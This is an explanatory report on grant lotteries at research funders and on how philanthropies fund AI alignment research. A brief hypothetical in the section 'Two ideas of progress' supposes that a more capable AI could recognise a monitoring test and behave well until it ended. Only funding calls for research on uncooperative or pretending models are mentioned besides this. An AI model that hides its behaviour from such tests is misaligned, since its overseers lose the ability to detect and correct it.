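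Chance plays a much larger part in the British Academy's lottery than in New Zealand's, because about 60 per cent of applications pass and enter the draw. In the 2025–26 awards, 19 per cent of more than 1,200 applications succeeded. If the usual share passed, each application in the draw had roughly a one-in-three chance.

The British Academy's partial randomisation trial has mainly tested fairness, and the clearest change has been in who applies. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13 to 19 per cent of applicants and from 11 to 17 per cent of winners.

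A general trend in British universities could have caused some of this. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) tested that possibility in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…* by comparing the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowship programmes. They found that about 500 more people applied each year after the switch, and that applications rose disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers. Emond works for the Academy and Barnett is helping it to analyse the trial, so the study was not independent, but the comparison makes a general trend a less likely explanation.

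Most of the change in Asian researchers' share of awards can be traced to a change in their share of applications. Before the lottery, their share of awards was about 0.85 times their share of applications. At that ratio, the 19 per cent of applications they submitted under the lottery would have brought them about 16 per cent of awards, close to the 17 per cent they won.

Broader figures suggest that selection also became more even. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that, after four rounds, non-white researchers had risen from 25 to 35 per cent of applicants and from 19 to 34 per cent of winners. Their share of awards was therefore about three-quarters of their share of applications at first and nearly equal to it later. The Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, said he had not expected the lottery to attract people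 who had previously ruled themselves out.

The mix of winners' institutions changed much less. The share of winners who were based outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, or who had no institution, rose from 85 to 87 per cent.

Results from another British funder suggest that much of the unfairness in earlier screening can remain after a draw. Since 2023, the Natural Environment Research Council has held draws among proposals that its reviewers rate just below the very best. NERC (2025) analysed the first four rounds and found that white applicants, men and people who had not declared a disability still had higher success rates, by about 9, 2 and 7 percentage points respectively. The draws happened to favour the other groups, and with more typical luck the gaps would have been about 12, 4 and 8 points. Drawing among every proposal that reviewers considered fundable would not have narrowed the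 gaps much. The numbers were small, and most of the gaps were within the range that chance could produce.

It is less clear whether the Academy has saved any work. If applications rise by 70 per cent, assessors must spend at least 41 per cent less time on each one before their total workload falls. The director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps fund the grants, said the lottery had reduced the burden on reviewers, but gave no figures.

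In April 2025 the Academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because grants can last two years and a three-year trial was too short to collect their results. No final evaluation had appeared by late 2026. In August, 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), a Chinese article on grant lotteries, listed the long-term quality of the research among the questions that trials had not yet answered.

### The Volkswagen Foundation's two sets of winners

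The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German research funder, ran a programme called "Experiment!" from 2013 to 2021 for risky ideas in engineering and the natural and life sciences. More than 5,000 people applied for grants of up to €120,000, and the foundation funded 183 projects. It added a lottery in 2017.

Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* describes how the lottery worked. The foundation's staff cut each round to a shortlist of 80 to 120 proposals. A jury then read these without the applicants' names and picked the best 15 to 20. The foundation then put every proposal the jury considered fundable, including the jury's picks, into a drum and drew as many as the jury had picked.

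The eight rounds averaged more than 600 applications each, so the staff removed about four in five before the jury saw any. Proposals with unfamiliar ideas had to pass this screening before the jury or the lottery could select them.

Under this design, experts picked one set of winners and a lottery picked another from the same pool. This tests a lottery's effect on output more directly than New Zealand's comparison of winners and losers. In both sets, 60 per cent of projects led to publications, and the number of patent applications did not differ. Ulrike Bischler, who ran the programme, concluded that the foundation had increased diversity without lowering quality.

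This result is encouraging but imprecise. Even if all 183 projects had been split equally between the two methods, the difference in publication rates would have had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and the real margin was wider because the early rounds had no lottery. The measure is also crude, since a project that published one minor paper counted as much as one that started a new field.

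Women received one in six grants before the lottery and one in four afterwards, which matched their share of applications. Knoke attributes this to age, because the lottery helped early-career researchers, more of whom are women. The pool of applicants stayed largely the same, according to *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), a report from DORA, which campaigns for better research assessment. The British Academy's pool changed a great deal, so the lottery itself probably explains more of the change here than it did there.

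Of the grantees who answered the foundation's survey, 92 per cent said the procedure promoted equal opportunities, and 80 per cent said it gave high-risk research a better chance. But all of them had won, and New Zealand's survey shows how much winning can improve people's opinion of a lottery. The jury's change of view may be better evidence of acceptance, since some members had doubts at first but all of them supported the procedure by the end.

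The lottery ended with the programme. In 2024 the foundation tried a different method in its humanities and social sciences programme, "Open Up". *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* describes how applicants reviewed each other's proposals while an ordinary panel made its own selection. The foundation had agreed to fund both sets of choices.

### Tie-breaks in Switzerland

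The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only among proposals that its ranking can't separate at the funding line. Research Professional News reported that the foundation tried this in a scheme for postdoctoral researchers between 2018 and 2020, then extended it to all its schemes. The foundation's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised* now lists the lottery as an option in its standard procedure.

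*Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that Swiss panels drew lots for only 8 of 134 applications, or 6 per cent. Some panel members had reservations, but acceptance grew over time. The Swiss scheme therefore tests whether panels will tolerate a lottery, and it treats tied applicants equally. It can't show much about research output or exploration, because so few draws will hardly change which projects the country funds.

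The lottery was still part of the rules in 2026. Researchers may now submit only one project proposal in twelve months, but fundsforNGOs (2026) reports an exception for proposals affected by random selection. Presumably this means people who lose a draw don't have to wait as long as those whose proposals the reviewers rejected.

### Which lotteries save work?

Holding a lottery after peer review seems to save little, because people have already done most of the work by the time a funder draws among approved proposals. In Times Higher Education's *Reputation risks of lotteries for research grants inhibit funders* (2021), leaders of funders that had pioneered the method described the savings as "negligible". This fits the Australian figures from Graves and colleagues, in which applicants bore most of the cost.

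The German teaching programme that held its lottery before peer review probably saved much more. Luebber and colleagues found that an applicant and any collaborators together spent about 11 hours on a short entry and 72 hours on a full proposal. They estimated that the 2024 round cost €4.19 million in total, 68 per cent less than the €13.13 million a conventional competition would have cost.

The second figure comes from a simulation based on applicants' own estimates of how likely they would have been to write a full proposal without a lottery. People who have just spent a few hours on an entry may overestimate their willingness to spend several days more. Even so, the saving would disappear only if the number of people applying without a lottery were about a third of what the simulation assumed.

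About half of the applicants preferred the method to conventional review, and almost as many preferred conventional review. Most liked the smaller workload, but only a quarter expected a lottery held first to lead to better projects.

### Has anyone measured novelty?

Avin's main argument for chance is that it lets a funder explore, but real lotteries have tested this claim least. The Volkswagen Foundation counted subjects and found that its lottery funded more projects from small fields, but a project in a small field can still be conventional. Shah said the British Academy was funding more ideas that "go against the stream" but gave no measurements.

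The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme provides the best evidence so far. Since 2019 it has offered grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for research that may well fail. The fund's board screens anonymous applications, an international jury decides which are fundable, and a draw helps choose the winners. Vingre, Machado and colleagues evaluated the programme for the fund in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (2026).

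Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that success in the programme depended less on applicants' past citations than success in the fund's ordinary grants did. It was more strongly linked to indicators of novelty and interdisciplinarity, such as publications that combine previously unconnected fields. The funded projects also varied more in the number of citations they received. About a quarter of the winners said that they had not achieved their original aims.

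These findings show that the programme as a whole supports more unusual research, but not that the lottery is the reason. The reason could also be that the programme's applications are anonymous, its grants are smaller and shorter, or its reviewers look specifically for risky ideas. A fair draw can remove a penalty for novelty but can't favour novel proposals, so any advantage they had must have come from the board, the jury or luck.

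The wider spread of citations is also different from exploration in Avin's sense. Projects on one narrow topic could vary widely in how often they are cited, and projects scattered across the landscape could all earn a similar number of citations. To measure exploration, a funder would have to compare the projects' topics with each other and with those of earlier research.

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) plans to develop the programme further, but says the changes depend on its budget for 2027 to 2029.

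### How large would a trial have to be?

A funder could test a lottery directly by randomly assigning applications to two groups, then letting a panel choose the winners in one and drawing lots in the other. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a test would require in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*. The requirements depend mostly on how large a difference the funder wants to detect, because the results of individual projects vary widely.

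Let d be the difference between the two groups' average results, measured in standard deviations. A common standard for trials is a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when none exists and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The number of funded projects needed in each group is then about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d² ≈ 21 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the first condition and the 1.28 from the second. Stafford and colleagues use a d of 0.4, which they consider a moderate effect. Dividing 21 by 0.16 gives a little over 131, so the trial needs 132 funded projects in each group, or 264 in total. If one application in five succeeds, the trial needs 1,320 applications.

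In one hypothetical example, a British funder of health research randomises only the applications that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. With 180 of these a year, it would take 7.3 years just to award the grants. If the research took another ten years to reach patients, the final results would arrive in about year 17.

The effects of peer review may well be smaller than 0.4. The next table applies the same formula to two differences found in earlier research on reviewers' scores. One is the advantage of average scores over a lottery among Wang's rejected papers, and the other is the extra citations that went with a ten-point better NIH score in Li and Agha's data.

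| Size of difference | d | Funded projects in total | Applications needed | Years at 180 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and colleagues' example | 0.4 | 264 | 1,320 | 7 |
| Average score against a lottery, rejected papers | 0.25 | 674 | 3,370 | 19 |
| Ten points in NIH scores | 0.075 | 7,472 | 37,360 | 208 |

By the same standard, New Zealand's trial could reliably have detected a difference between winners and losers only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations, so its inconclusive result is no surprise. The British Academy should learn more, because a single round with about 250 winners and 500 losers could detect a difference as small as 0.25 standard deviations. But the Academy draws lots for all its grants, so it can measure the effect of winning but not whether a panel would have chosen better. If it had let a panel choose half the winners, two rounds would have provided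 enough grants for Stafford and colleagues' example.

Breakthroughs are even harder to study because they are rare. If 1 per cent of the projects chosen by a panel led to a breakthrough, and a lottery doubled this to 2 per cent, a trial would need about 3,100 funded projects in each group to detect the difference reliably.

A trial of this kind would also miss part of the benefit that Avin's model predicts. In the model, a lottery helps partly because its winners reveal new areas, which reviewers can then judge. If the two groups worked in the same field, the panel would learn from the lottery's discoveries and the difference between the groups would shrink. A proper test would assign whole fields to either the lottery or panel review. Each field would then count as one observation, however many grants it contained, and few funders have hundreds of fields.

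Funders could measure novelty much sooner. Stafford and colleagues suggest "shadow experiments", in which a panel makes its decisions as usual while a computer simulates the lottery draws the funder could have held instead. If the panel funds 10 of 100 acceptable proposals, the computer can draw thousands of random sets of ten from the same 100. Comparing the panel's choices with these sets would show whether it picks less novel or more closely related projects than chance would. The funder would need a reasonable measure of novelty, but would not have to change any awards or wait for the projects' results.

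## How do philanthropic funders choose alignment research today?

Unlike all the funders that have tried lotteries, philanthropists who fund AI alignment research often don't start with a set of competing applications. At the largest of these philanthropies, staff usually find the people they want to support and then work out a grant with them, so there may be no rejected proposals to compare with the winners.

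Alignment research is the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Researchers pursue several alignment agendas, each with its own methods and assumptions. They disagree partly because nobody can yet test a method on the far more capable systems it may eventually be needed to control.

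### Two ideas of progress

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical AI safety research, gives two reasons for funding the work. The first is to control AI agents that are about as capable as people. Researchers can study this with current models, for example by having one team build safeguards while another tries to break them. The second is to find methods that would still work on systems far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy expected many current techniques to fail on those systems because they rely on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers, so it also wanted a more principled theory of how AI systems behave.

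Suppose a team builds a monitor that catches nearly every sabotage attempt by a current model. A researcher with the first aim would call this clear progress, but one with the second might see little, because a more capable system could recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

Funders also disagree about how fast AI will develop. Fundamental research can take decades to become useful, so its value depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive and whether AI can speed up the research. Two funders could therefore agree about everything in a proposal and still value it differently.

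### How concentrated is the money?

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a summer digest, covers 11 funders. Its figures, many of which are estimates, include policy work and training as well as alignment research. The last column below shows each funder's total divided by its number of grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
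| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | 226 | $1.8M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | – | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 89 | $390,000 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | – | – |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 27 | $370,000 |
| AISTOF | $10M | – | – | – |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | 234 | $26,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3M | – | – | – |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250M | 0 | – |
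| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $20M | 0 | – |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | $4M | 0 | – |

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, provided 72 per cent of the $554 million total for 2025, and its expected share for 2026 is 56 per cent. Economists often measure concentration by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares, which gives the number of equal funders that would be just as concentrated. That number is 1.8 for 2025 and an expected 2.6 for 2026. Much of the change depends on a guess about the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) commits at least $1 billion over a year, but that money is split among AI safety, medicine, jobs and other programmes.

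The number of grants tells a different story, since Manifund made slightly more of them than Coefficient Giving did.

Coefficient Giving's own figures differ a little from the digest's. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Only part of this money pays for technical research. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the technical team's grants at over $150 million in 2025.

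The funders are also less independent of each other than the table suggests. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have provided most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has distributed across all causes (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Moskovitz also joined the first round of Lightcone Commons, alongside Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But Coefficient Giving is becoming less dependent on one couple. Tuna said in an interview with Stanford PACS (2026) that other donors had provided over $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of the total of just over $1 billion reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger 2026).

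New donors could change these shares quickly. Smith cites an estimate that employees and investors made rich by Anthropic and OpenAI could give roughly $40 billion a year to all causes. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects many of them to choose safe, easily understood projects by default, or to give the money to cautious organisations that make correlated mistakes. Mowshowitz was arguing for an alternative and planned to be one of its evaluators.

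### Staff judgment

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages, although some of its funds skip the first:

1. A staff member, the grant investigator, finds a promising person or organisation, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior staff.
2. If they agree, the investigator looks into the plan, the budget and the likely obstacles. This usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time.
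3. The investigator writes a fuller case, and senior staff approve or reject it.
4. An outside partner, such as a foundation, does the legal checks and makes the formal decision. More than 99.5 per cent of the grants that staff have approved go through.
5. The investigator checks on progress, often every six months, and considers a renewal as the grant nears its end.

Coefficient Giving has since sped up its approval process. A typical AI safety grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received approval for $10 million to start an institute.

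Relying on so few people is deliberate. Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far* explains that Open Philanthropy wanted to make bets based on an expert's knowledge of a field rather than on evidence anyone could check. Under a 2017 rule, senior staff should understand and support at least half of each programme officer's grantmaking, and be able to imagine supporting at least 90 per cent if they knew more. The officer could spend the other 10 per cent without meeting either test. The current process still gives some senior staff a small pool for grants of this kind.

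An investigator with this much freedom can fund an idea that a panel would reject based on its average score. But the idea has to reach the investigator first, and Coefficient Giving notes in its conflict-of-interest policy that investigators often have close ties to grantees and other funders in their field. Investigators must keep a list of these relationships. Such ties may make them both better informed and more biased. Tartari and Kolympiris reported both effects among NIH reviewers judging work close to their own.

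Coefficient Giving's staff also judge people as much as projects. Toner writes that when a person or organisation is strong enough, the idea they propose is mostly evidence that they could use more money. This makes Coefficient Giving resemble the funders that Avin says his results do not cover.

Coefficient Giving's largest recent grants go to organisations and last two or three years. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, after a $36 million grant in November 2025. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gets $68 million over three years, more than twice what it received in the previous four years. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging such grantees to ask for more money. It also starts new organisations, and its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation.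 It says staff time is the main limit on its growth.

### Open calls for named topics

When Open Philanthropy invited applications in 2025, it asked for a 300-word summary and aimed to reply within two weeks. Applicants who passed this stage wrote a full proposal, and the funder planned to decide about two months later. It expected to spend roughly $40 million on grants of $50,000 to $5 million, for projects lasting six months to two years.

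The call named 21 research areas. A star marked the eight that staff were especially eager to fund, and a dagger marked three where proposals would face a high bar. The starred areas included tests of whether safeguards can contain an uncooperative AI, and experiments on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. The daggered areas were conceptual work on AI risk, new and more transparent designs for language models, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", meaning entirely new agendas for controlling systems far beyond human ability.

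Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew, and was willing to fund some work outside it. Its starred and daggered topics still reflect a preference for familiar work similar to the one Boudreau and colleagues measured, although applicants could see Open Philanthropy's preference in advance. That preference may be justified, because a proposal for a new agenda is harder to check and more likely to fail.

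### Giving several people their own budgets

In regranting, a donor gives several people their own budgets, and each can make grants without asking the others. Manifund, an online platform that Austin Chen founded in 2023, works partly this way. It publishes its grants, can complete one in days, and also handles payments for other schemes. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026) describes a $1 million round with grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and three named reviewers, one of whom asked for "weird maybe-cool ideas".

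The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses regranting to screen applications. Trusted people called speculators can approve a quick "speculation grant", which most recipients get within a month. An application is guaranteed evaluation in the main round only if it has received one of these grants. The fund reports that over 95 per cent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one. An unusual project can therefore be considered if one speculator supports it, but a project that interests none of them will rarely be considered.

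Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, adds a way to repay the people who take these early risks. Suppose a "direct grantor" gives a project $10,000 straight away. If the project wins money in the next full round, the first $10,000 of that money goes back into the grantor's budget (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Grantors whose projects win later funding can keep making grants, while those who back projects nobody else values run out of money unless a donor tops up their budgets. The rule rewards grantors for finding good projects early, but also for guessing what later evaluators will like.

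### Combining several people's valuations

In its main rounds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process, short for "simulation process". Evaluators, called recommenders, state how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant, given what the applicant has already received. These values normally fall as an applicant gets more money. A program then lets the recommenders take turns giving money wherever they value the next dollar most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender by valuing them in a similar way.

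In this invented example of taking turns, Maya and Tom can each give away $100,000, in steps of $50,000. The table shows how much they value the first and second $50,000 given to each project.

| Project | Maya | Tom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 10, then 6 | 4, then 2 | 7, then 4 |
| Mathematical theory | 3, then 0 | 9, then 7 | 6, then 3.5 |
| New benchmark | 5, then 4 | 6, then 2 | 5.5, then 3 |

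Maya gives her first $50,000 to monitoring, and Tom gives his to theory. Maya then values more monitoring at 6 and the benchmark at 5, so she chooses monitoring again. Tom values more theory at 7 and the benchmark at 6, so he chooses theory again. Monitoring and theory each get $100,000, and the benchmark gets nothing. If they had spent the whole $200,000 according to their average values, monitoring would have received $100,000, and theory and the benchmark $50,000 each.

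The S-process therefore protects projects that one person values highly, much as a golden ticket does. Wang's finding that a lone supporter's score adds little is a reason to doubt the value of this protection. However, a recommender's support may be more informative than such a score, because backing one project leaves less money for the others.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much recommenders' choices can differ. Six recommenders worked in a main group, three in a group concerned with fairness and three in a group concerned with freedom. The freedom group recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long known for theoretical work on alignment, while the main group recommended $46,000 and the fairness group nothing. Of the 88 recommendations in the published list, only one group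 supported 33 and all three supported nine. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because a group may give nothing to a project it likes if others have already given enough.

The fund also included a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's values. It directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the $34.33 million total.

Recommenders have little time for each application. Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, reports that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications after the first filter, and that recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on the work. That is at most nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz usually spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. A round takes six to eight months.

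Lightcone Commons uses a version of the same method but plans a round every three months and lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. It pays evaluators 2 per cent of the money they direct. Donors can follow evaluators, choose projects themselves, or both. If two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has $2 million to give and wants a project to receive $100,000, while the other has $1 million and wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The first donor pays about $67,000 in total and the second about $83,000.

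### How do independent researchers get money?

Independent researchers live on grants and have no post at a university, company or institute. One of the best-known places for them to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund, which opened in 2017 and is now closing. According to EA Funds, which housed it, the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. The fund's list of borderline cases, with details disguised, includes a six-month stipend for someone to continue independent safety research.

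The LTFF's managers spent most of their working time on research, policy or running organisations, and chose grants on the side. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) says they now have other work that seems more valuable. The fund's departing head also found that grants to individuals could be legally complicated and took a disproportionate amount of time. The old managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons.

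The rest will help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has about $1 million and a full-time head. It takes applications at any time, including from individuals, and its grants will typically be below $150,000. EA Funds expects most of these grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to make up for the others.

Elsewhere, individuals face extra conditions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports them only if they have a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that can legally receive the money for them. Its 2025 list includes three individuals, John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor, whose research received a combined $690,000, or 2 per cent of the total. Coefficient Giving can fund individuals, but its *Request for Proposals* on AI and forecasting, which closed in February 2026, set a higher bar for them than for nonprofit organisations. Lightcone Commons accepts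 individuals and offers to act as their fiscal sponsor if their work counts as charitable.

These figures don't show how much independent researchers receive. As a rough guide, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, which specialise in small grants, gave about $9 million in 2025, or 1.6 per cent of the total in the table of funders. But some of that went to organisations, and Coefficient Giving has a separate programme for people who want to move into the field.

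Many newcomers enter the field through courses and fellowships. BlueDot Impact trains people in AI safety and began making small grants in 2026, and MATS places fellows with experienced mentors. EA Funds thinks the field has plenty of programmes for developing talent but far fewer for starting organisations. It warns that applicants who wait too long for funding may take a PhD place or a secure job instead. The grant totals don't show how many people enter by each route or how long they stay.

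### Acceptance rates and lotteries

Acceptance rates are available mainly for open calls. The Alignment Project, an international programme led by UK AISI, received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5 per cent succeeded. It is a government programme with partners, and its £27 million is small compared with Coefficient Giving's budget. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a general grants programme that had a similar rate, funding 42 of 654 applications (*ACX Grants Results 2025*, 2025).

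The rate is harder to define for the larger funders. Coefficient Giving's figure of 99.5 per cent covers only grants that its staff have already chosen to support, so it doesn't count researchers whom no investigator contacted as rejections. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators remove some applications before the recommenders see them, so the main round's success rate would overstate an applicant's chances.

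None of the philanthropic procedures described here includes a lottery, even to break ties. The S-process has little need for one, because it can divide money between two equally valued projects. Luck still matters, since a proposal's chances may depend on which investigator hears about it or which speculator reads it. But these people choose what to look at, so proposals don't get the equal chance that a lottery would give them.

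## What do the models suggest for alignment grantmaking?

Max Daniel spent about 90 hours looking for conditions under which funders in the effective altruism community should choose grants at random. The community tries to find the most effective ways to help others, and several funders of alignment research grew out of it. Daniel concluded that the research on lotteries gives these funders very little guidance, and remained unsure whether any of them would benefit from making their decisions partly at random.

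Much of the evidence Daniel reviewed came from agent-based models, which simulate many individuals following fixed rules, like the researchers in Avin's model. Daniel's main example of what can go wrong is a 2010 model of company promotions by Pluchino and colleagues, in which promoting people at random worked better than promoting the best performers. The model assumed that people's performance in one job is unrelated to their performance in the next. Daniel compares this to rolling dice again to get a higher total. Rolling a six again loses 2.5 points on average, and rolling a one again gains 2.5. Promoting the best performers is like rolling the sixes again, so promoting at random does better, but promoting the worst performers, which is like rolling the ones again, does better still. A follow-up paper left out that last strategy.

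Daniel found similar faults in other models. Many were too complicated for anyone to see why they gave their results, and hardly any modellers except Harnagel had checked theirs against data. Modellers also tended to compare lotteries with weak alternatives.

Avin's model did better in the review than most. Avin explained his assumptions, defended the vision range with evidence and tested what happened when he changed it. Daniel still objected that the map has only two dimensions and that the funding methods compared with the lottery explore as little as possible. The evidence for the vision range is also weaker than Daniel thought, because the medical school experiment can't measure steps on a map.

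Daniel advises starting from a particular funding decision. The funder should ask how each grant affects its later choices, try to design a rule that accounts for this, and draw lots only if that proves too much work. Daniel judged rules only by the expected value of the grants they select, and so didn't weigh other arguments for lotteries, such as fairness or less effort for applicants.

### When is a lottery hard to beat?

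Avin told Daniel that funders are less likely to beat a lottery when they don't know what other funders will decide, when they expect to wait a long time for results, or when people disagree deeply about how to value the options. These suggestions came from a private exchange, and Avin's simulations did not test them.

Alignment funders are often uncertain about each other's plans, and new donors are making this worse. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows which causes they will choose. But funders can now find out more about each other. Lightcone Commons shows its funders all the applications and almost all the evaluations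 before they commit any money, and simulates how everyone's money would be distributed. Manifund's *Trace* is a database of public AI safety grant records. A funder that uses both can allow for much of what others are doing.

How long funders wait for results depends on the research agenda. A team that tests safeguards on current models can learn within months whether they work, but nobody can yet properly test a theory about far more capable systems.

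Alignment research most clearly meets the condition of deep disagreement. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that jobs and funding push researchers away from ambitious problems. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that he was glad people had pursued the Alignment Research Center's ambitious programme. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, had probably been "pretty bad" for AI safety because it drew people away from other work. Researchers know this agenda well and still disagree about whether it has helped.

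Avin's simulations can't represent a dispute like this, because every project in them has one value that everybody accepts. Disagreement may still be a good reason to use chance, but the simulations aren't evidence for that. A funder could also respond to disagreement by dividing its money among people with different views, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does.

### How much of the field is out of sight?

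In Avin's simulations, there are 200 possible projects for every researcher, and reviewers can judge only a tenth of the projects at the start. Alignment funders can probably judge a larger share. The four funders with 2025 grant counts in the earlier table made 576 grants that year. If each grant were one project at a random point on a landscape of 10,000 possible projects, reviewers with Avin's vision range could judge about 70 per cent of the landscape. That share would fall to a tenth only if the field had about 115,000 possible projects.

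This estimate is crude because many of the grants paid for policy work or training, and a single grant to an organisation can support dozens of projects. How closely the projects cluster matters more than either of these problems. If all 576 projects fell within one fifth of the landscape, reviewers could judge little beyond that fifth. A funder considering a lottery should therefore find out how similar existing projects are.

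Several funders acknowledge limits on what they can judge. Astral Codex Ten turned down some good ideas because its evaluators couldn't study them closely enough to feel comfortable supporting them. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* says that its grant programme, funded with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, can consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. A project that no such expert knows about has no chance of funding there, much as it would have none under *best_visible*, Avin's stand-in for peer review.

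But alignment funders can look for projects, whereas the funder in Avin's model waits for proposals. Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) describes grantmakers recruiting founders for projects that don't exist yet. A funder that notices an empty region of the landscape can pay someone to explore it. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists information value among the fund's considerations, which is a step towards exploring on purpose. However, staff can only look for things they have thought of, and EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for.

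### What if money isn't the constraint?

Every grant in Avin's model goes to one project at the expense of another. In alignment, the scarcest resource may instead be grantmakers' time. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If they have to distribute $1 billion a year, each will be responsible for about $17 million to $33 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money may take years to spend for this reason. (80,000 Hours gives career advice, and Coefficient Giving is its main funder.)

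If money is plentiful, an unfamiliar project is worth funding if its value exceeds its cost and the time needed to assess it, even if a familiar project would be better. A lottery saves some of that time.

Saving time helps only if there are enough good projects to draw from. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that when staff looked for technical projects they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent ones were ready to fund. There may really be few, in which case a lottery would mostly fund weak work. Or staff may have failed to recognise the good ones, and a search by the same staff can't show which explanation is right.

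### New AI systems and new researchers

In Avin's model, a project's value changes only when researchers finish other projects. In alignment, it also changes when AI companies release new systems. A new system might make a safety problem more urgent, or behave in a way that makes a method useless. This gives funders less reason to distrust rankings when grants are short, and alignment grants are often much shorter than the five-year average in Avin's model. Suppose that new systems overturn 30 per cent of a funder's estimates each year. After a six-month grant, 84 per cent of the original estimates would still hold, compared with 17 per cent after five years.

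Reviewers can also read about a new AI system and change their minds, whereas the reviewers in Avin's model can't see most of the new hills that discoveries create. Rapid progress in AI is therefore a better argument for short grants and frequent reviews than for lotteries. It also favors supporting several agendas, since one new system could lower the value of every project that relies on the same method.

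The case for a lottery also depends on where new researchers start, which for many is a fellowship with a mentor. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the projects and mentors that four of these programmes listed publicly, and treats each project as a clue to the agenda a senior researcher is following. A physicist who joins such a programme will probably start on work close to the mentor's, and in Sakamoto's terms it is this starting point that matters, rather than the physicist's original discipline.

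The programmes are also very selective. Pivotal Research usually accepts about 3 per cent of applicants to its fellowship. At that rate, its 129 alumni would imply about 4,300 applications. Some of the people it rejected may have unfamiliar ideas, and they are also the most likely to leave the field.

Other routes are more open. In its 2025 call for technical research, Coefficient Giving invited applications from people who had barely thought about the topics it listed, and noted that many researchers had successfully moved into safety work. But the list steers newcomers towards familiar areas. In Sakamoto's simulations, baseline funding did better than a lottery when fewer than about one newcomer in five started somewhere new. Nobody seems to have measured that share for alignment, but judging by the fellowships, it could be low.

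### Fifty years or five?

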